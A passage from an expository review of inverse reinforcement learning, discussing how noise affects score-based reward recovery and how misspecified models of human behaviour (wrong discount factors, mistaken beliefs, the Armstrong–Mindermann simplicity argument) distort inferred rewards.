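To fix this, OuYang and colleagues add a classification task to score matching. They draw samples at several noise levels and train the model to tell which level each sample came from, using only the energies. This connects the levels where the clusters are separate to those where they overlap. Suppose half of the examples near the driver's obstacle are clean and half have noise with σ = 2. Of the examples at position 3, about 78 percent are clean. A model with the right energy at high noise but a 50–50 split at low noise would predict 95 percent, and training on the many examples there would correct it. With two noise levels, the method needs only one more network evaluation than score matching. EnergyFlow's energy already takes the noise level as an input, so the same loss could in principle be added, but Ji and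 colleagues train with score matching alone.

### The price of noise

Reading Q from a high-noise energy instead would avoid the blindness but flatten the preferences within each cluster. For a normal distribution with variance v, noise multiplies the slope by v/(v + σ²), so noise with the same variance as the steady driver's steering halved the estimated slope. Noise with σ = 2 would cut the slope within the clusters around the obstacle to 6 percent of its true value, so careless passes would look almost as good as careful ones.

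An analyst can take the gap between clusters from a moderate noise level and the slopes from a low one if the clusters have equal widths, as they do in the table, where σ = 1 leaves the gap at 2.20. With unequal widths the gap is wrong, because noise preserves the share of actions in each cluster, while Q depends on the height of the peak. If passes on the right had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, their peak would be five times as high, and the true gap would be only 0.59α. The gap at σ = 1 would still be 2.09α, because the noise makes the two widths nearly equal. The analyst would have to combine the shares from high noise with the widths from low noise, and choose the noise levels separately for each state.

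Ji and colleagues tested how the noise level affects EnergyFlow's reward. They evaluated the energy at five times t on the noise schedule, where t = 0 has the least noise and t = 1 the most. They then trained a new policy on each reward to fit a nut on a peg. The noise levels σ in the table follow from their schedule, σ = 0.01 × 1000^t.

| Evaluation time t | Noise σ | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
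| 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 94.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0101 | 95.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.0107 | 88.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 78.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 72.6% |

Ji and colleagues call the performance robust for times from 0.0001 to 0.01. The noise increases by only 7 percent across that range, but the success rate still drops by 7 points between the second row and the third. Flattening can't easily explain that drop, because it would change the slope by only about a tenth of 1 percent for an action with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the highest noise level tested, the same slope would shrink by 91 percent, yet the policy still succeeded nearly three times out of four. The success rate is evidently a crude measure of how accurate the slopes are, and some of the variation may come from the training runs.

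The results support evaluating the energy at very low noise, in line with the theory. They don't test mode blindness, because nobody knows whether the demonstrators on this task used separate clusters of actions, or how much Q would differ between those clusters.

LFIRL's sharp drop in performance in the smallest maze under eight times the noise supports the same conclusion. The drop was smaller in the largest maze, where the success rate fell from 31 to 25 percent.

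### Fewer demonstrations and a different source of scores

Chen and colleagues also repeated their experiments with half and then a quarter of the demonstrations. LFIRL's performance generally declined as the data shrank, though they describe it as still competitive. In their explanation, the first stage learns Q from the neighbourhoods of expert actions, so fewer demonstrations leave larger areas without supervision, and the errors pass on to V and the reward. They list this dependence on demonstrations as the method's main limitation.

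The explanation is plausible, but almost any method does worse with less data. In the kitchen task, a quarter of the demonstrations is only about five. One could isolate the effect of coverage by fixing the number of demonstrations and varying how widely the expert's actions are spread.

Another experiment replaced the diffusion policy with one trained by *flow matching*. This method draws a straight line from a random noise vector ε to an expert action a, so that the point a fraction u of the way along is x = (1 − u)ε + ua. A network learns the velocity a − ε from x, u and the state. If its prediction is v, the average noise is x − uv, and the score is

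−(x − uv)/(1 − u).

Close to the expert's action, u is nearly 1, and dividing by 1 − u magnifies errors. At u = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the velocity becomes an error of about 1 in the score. Diffusion policies have a similar weakness at low noise.

With the same number of training epochs, the flow-matching version generally recovered worse rewards. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two methods may converge at different speeds, and that flow matching may be more sensitive to the training budget, the schedule and the accuracy of integration. Integration accuracy matters when a policy generates actions, but it can't explain the difference here because LFIRL calculates the score directly from the velocity. Training both models until they stop improving would show whether flow matching gives worse scores or just needs more epochs.

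## Whether experts act as the soft-optimal model assumes

Every method described so far treats the frequency of an action as a measure of its value. If an expert's choices vary for some other reason, even a perfect estimate of the policy will lead to the wrong reward. This is called *behavioural misspecification*, meaning that the analyst's model of how rewards produce behaviour differs from how the expert behaves.

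We can't tell from the expert's policy alone whether the expert is soft-optimal. Every policy that gives each action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, such as log π, so a good fit is no evidence for the model. Held-out data from the same environment don't help much, because they come from the same policy. Ziebart's success in predicting held-out taxi routes shows that a few features of the roads summarise the drivers' choices well, but not that the drivers choose soft-optimally.

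### One policy, several explanations

The same policy can imply different rewards, depending on how its randomness is explained. Suppose road A leads to a junction with one onward road, road B leads to a junction with ten, and all the onward roads are equally good. A driver takes A and B equally often. If the variation is error, as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes, A and B have the same reward. If the driver is soft-optimal, the soft value of the junction with ten roads is higher by α log 10, or 2.3α. With γ = 0.9, road B's reward must then be 2.1α lower than road A's to explain the even split.

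Other sources of variation don't fit either account. If the motorway accounts for 70 percent of recorded trips, the soft-optimal model with α = 2 implies that the motorway is 1.7 minutes better than the back road. But the trips might come from 100 drivers, of whom 70 always take the motorway and 30 always take the back road. If a new motorway toll costs as much as one minute of driving, the model predicts that the motorway's share will fall to 59 percent. Nobody will switch, however, if each driver prefers their usual road by ten minutes. Records that identify individual drivers would reveal this mistake, because no single driver's choices vary.

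The record might also come from one driver who listens to traffic reports that the analyst doesn't hear. Say the motorway takes 10 minutes when clear and 30 when jammed, and the back road always takes 16. The motorway is clear on 70 percent of days, and the driver takes it on exactly those days. Both roads take 16 minutes on average, so without the reports the driver would have no reason to prefer either. In the economists' account, the traffic report counts as a private shock, but a shock with only two possible values is far from a Gumbel distribution.

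With continuous actions, physical error can look like indifference. If one driver's steering angle has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another's has 0.2 because of a tremor, then under the model the second driver minds a given steering error only a quarter as much. A score-based method would recover this difference, even though the two drivers may care equally about staying in their lane.

Habit has the opposite effect. A driver who started using the motorway while the back road was closed, and never went back, appears to have a strong preference for it. Each trip looks like new evidence of that preference, though the driver may have decided only once. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) lists departures from the standard model that researchers have studied, including errors that persist over time, mistaken beliefs about where actions lead, limited planning and sensitivity to risk.

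### Which mistakes reward inference tolerates

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much error in the model a method can tolerate. Skalse and Abate formalise this. Let f be the rule that the analyst assumes for turning a reward into a policy, and g the rule that the expert really follows. If the true reward is R, the analyst observes the policy g(R) and picks a reward R̂ such that f(R̂) = g(R). The model f is *robust* to g if every such R̂ ranks all policies in the same order as R.

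The full definition adds three conditions to exclude awkward cases. f must be able to explain every policy that g can produce, f must recover the right order when there is no mistake, and f and g must differ. A weaker version requires only that R̂ and R have the same best policies, and another allows the rewards to differ by a distance of up to ε, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table shows which mistakes the three standard models tolerate. "Softmax with error" applies the softmax formula to the ordinary Q-function.

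| Assumed model | Tolerated if R̂ must rank all policies correctly | Tolerated if only the best policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | Wrong temperature only | Some other mistakes, with no simple description |
| Softmax with error | Wrong temperature only | Any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most |
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |

The right-hand entry in the second row covers people whose errors follow almost any pattern, as long as their most common choice is the best one. Under the soft-optimal model, however, an expert's most common action need not have the highest ordinary Q-value, because the expert may favour an action that leads to more variety later.

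The tolerance for a wrong temperature is useful because behaviour alone doesn't determine the temperature. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the resulting loss grows only with the square of the error. For the driver with Q-values of −20 and −22, if the analyst uses α = 2 but the recovered reward is 10 percent too large, using that reward loses the equivalent of about 0.11 seconds per choice. A 20 percent error raises the loss to about 0.44 seconds.

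### A small error in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models, including the soft-optimal one, tolerates any error in the discount factor unless actions have no effect on the next state. They explain why with a three-state example in which an agent can go from the first state to the last either directly or through the middle one.

Suppose a customer can either decline a sofa, for a reward of zero, or take it now and pay £100 next year. The customer's discount factor is 0.95 and α is £1. If the sofa is worth £94.50 to the customer, taking it has a Q-value of 94.50 − 95 = −0.50, so the customer declines with probability 0.62. An analyst who knows about the bill but assumes a discount factor of 0.96 will infer from the same choice probabilities that the sofa is worth £95.50. At the customer's real discount factor, that value would make taking the sofa £0.50 better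 than declining it, which reverses the customer's preference.

Comparing the true and recovered rewards at 0.96 instead works for this customer, but not for one who values the sofa at £95.50. The analyst would infer a value of £96.50 for that customer. At 0.96, taking the sofa is better under the recovered reward, but declining is better under the true one.

The error in the sofa's value equals the bill times the error in the discount factor. With a bill of £10,000, a discount factor error of 0.0001 would produce the same error in the sofa's value. Since the theorem puts no limit on the size of later payments, no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. But if the analyst used 0.96 throughout, the recovered reward would still reproduce the customer's choices. The mistake causes problems when someone interprets the reward or combines it with a different discount factor.

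### Mistaken beliefs and imperfect policies

Errors in the transition probabilities cause similar problems, even when the expert makes them. Suppose the motorway has jams on 10 percent of days and takes 12 minutes on average, while the back road takes 16. The driver believes that jams occur half the time, so he expects the motorway to take 20 minutes. With α = 2, he takes it only 12 percent of the time. An analyst who assumes that he knows the real frequency will infer an extra dislike of the motorway worth 8 minutes. If a new sign then shows drivers the real frequency, the analyst will predict no change, but this driver will take the motorway 88 percent of the time.

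Rawat and Rust point out that methods that avoid modelling the transitions implicitly make the same assumption, because they use recorded next states, which reflect what happened rather than what the expert expected.

Small errors in the policy can also cause serious errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that for any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, there are two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders but lead to almost identical policies. For example, if one of two actions is better by 0.01α, a soft-optimal expert chooses it with probability 0.5025, and if it is worse by the same amount, with probability 0.4975. It takes about 40,000 observed choices to separate these probabilities by two standard errors.

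Such weak preferences may be rare, and getting them wrong usually does little harm. To exclude them, an analyst would have to set a minimum strength for the preferences themselves. Excluding small rewards isn't enough, because potential shaping can make a reward arbitrarily large without strengthening any preference.

These theorems all concern the worst case. They rule out a general guarantee, but a better model of people may still be worth the effort. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan (2021), who found that a wrong behaviour model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

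### Can simplicity separate goals from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an analyst who doesn't assume a behaviour model can't infer one together with the reward from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward paired with a *planner*, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. Even if the analyst knows the policy perfectly, every reward remains possible, because for any reward there is a planner that maps it to that policy.

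A driver who takes the fastest road home may want to get home early and plan well, or may want to get home late and always choose the worst action for that goal. Watching the driver in other cities doesn't separate these explanations, because both predict the fastest road in every city. This problem is worse than the ambiguity due to potential shaping, which a second environment can often reduce.

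Most people would reject the backward planner as far-fetched, and the usual way to formalise that judgement is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
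2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into a pair that explains nothing. The planner can ignore the reward and output the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere. Or the planner can maximise immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. These pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. A pair that captures our ordinary judgements about the person's goals and biases is probably longer. Reversing both its reward and its planner adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't tell a goal from its opposite.

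The pair that maximises immediate reward is the deterministic counterpart of using log π as the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge one weakness, that program length depends on the programming language. In a language with human psychology built in, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. They restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, which have no agreed definition. But choosing a language because it favours the sensible explanation would only move the assumption about people into the language.

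A better reply is to use information besides the behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* concludes from the argument that a method must either assume a behaviour model or learn one from data, and it does the latter. If the training examples include people whose rewards are known, they will rule out a planner that reverses every goal. This helps only if the people in the examples make the same kinds of mistake as the person whose reward is unknown. Skalse and Abate note that an earlier attempt to learn the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

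Whether the argument matters also depends on what the analyst wants the reward for. A planner that ignores the reward may still have the driver's whole process of searching for fast roads built into its program. It would then predict routes in a new city as well as any other model. So an analyst can ignore the argument when only predicting the driver's route, but not when trying to help the driver, because the competing explanations call for opposite kinds of help.

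Methods based on soft optimality avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance, with a positive temperature, so that likely actions are good ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they can't be learned from observation. They also note that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions. An analyst may therefore have good reason to assume that a driver isn't trying to get home late, even though that reason doesn't come from the driving record.

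### Tests on people

The most direct way to check a behaviour model is to fit it to people under one set of conditions and predict what others do under different ones. Rawat and Rust cite two studies that did this with field experiments. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) studied a Mexican programme that paid families to send their children to school. They fitted a model of family decisions to the control group, which received no payments. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) modelled readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each chapter whether to continue. In their model, a reader's reward depends on the text of the chapters, and its level is fixed by assuming that a reader who quits receives zero reward from then on.

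In both studies, the model fitted to the control group predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. Rawat and Rust call the predictions accurate but give no figures for the errors. The results are still better evidence for the model than a good fit, because they concern changed conditions. But they are evidence about the whole model, including the restrictions on the reward, the assumed beliefs and the normalisation. They don't support the softmax formula in particular, since a model with another distribution of private shocks might have predicted the changes equally well.

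When the reward is known, researchers can use behaviour to test the rest of the model. Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that a professional tennis server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They inferred players' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chances, and argued that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve suboptimally. An analyst who assumed accurate beliefs would have had to attribute the same serves to a preference for certain directions. Rawat and Rust also cite laboratory experiments from 2025 in which people's suboptimal choices came from beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

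Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study that found observable differences between human demonstrations and data generated under the standard assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a racing study in which learning agents rewarded for fast laps matched human speed but controlled the car in a fundamentally different way. A desire for fast laps alone therefore doesn't explain how people drive. People may also care about other things, or they may have limits that the agents lack.

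### The case for using the model anyway

The soft-optimal model can be useful even if it is wrong about why people act. The reward it implies still reproduces the policy in the original environment, and if that reward depends on a few features, it may summarise behaviour far more compactly than a table of action probabilities. For example, the engineers behind Google Maps could measure whether their fitted reward improved recommended routes without determining whether drivers enjoy variety or make mistakes.

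The softmax formula also has more than one justification. Rawat and Rust cite a 2015 result by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay about a person who loses utility by gathering information before choosing, with the loss based on entropy. The person's best strategy leads to softmax choices. But the result covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence means tracking how the person's beliefs change.

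Evidence can contradict the soft-optimal model if the analyst restricts the reward. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives a simulated example. The researchers generated 100 trajectories from a driver with limited attention, which was biased in opposite directions for ice and traffic cones. They then searched for the reward parameters, temperature, rate of random choices and discount factor that best fitted the driving. Even the best combination failed to capture the behaviour. The researchers had looked for a scenario in which the model would fail, so the example shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

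Choices over time provide another test. Suppose a person chooses between £100 today and £110 tomorrow, and then between £100 in 30 days and £110 in 31 days. If the reward depends only on the amount, a soft-optimal person with a fixed discount factor must favour the same amount both times, though the extra 30 days can bring the second choice closer to 50–50. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount *hyperbolically*, which means they are more impatient about delays that start now than about later ones. Such a person can favour the £100 today but the £110 in 31 days, which no fixed discount factor allows.

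A change of environment can test the model even without such restrictions, as long as the reward stays the same. After "move" breaks, the two-state expert's log-odds of choosing "stay" are −1.386 + 0.5[V(2) − V(1)] in state 1 and 1.386 − 0.5[V(2) − V(1)] in state 2. These add up to zero, so the model predicts that the probabilities of "stay" in the two states add up to one, whatever the reward normalisation, discount factor or temperature. If the expert responded to the broken action by choosing "stay" 90 percent of the time in both states, either the model would be wrong or the reward would have changed.

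Larger problems allow many more checks of this kind. With 100 junctions and five roads at each, observing a driver in two settings gives 500 equations if the discount factors and temperature are known. At most 199 are needed to determine the unknown soft values, which leaves at least 301 independent checks on whether the driver's behaviour fits the model.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. An expert who acted purely from habit and ignored the broken action would still choose "stay" with probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2. These probabilities add up to one, so this test can't distinguish habit from soft-optimal choice.
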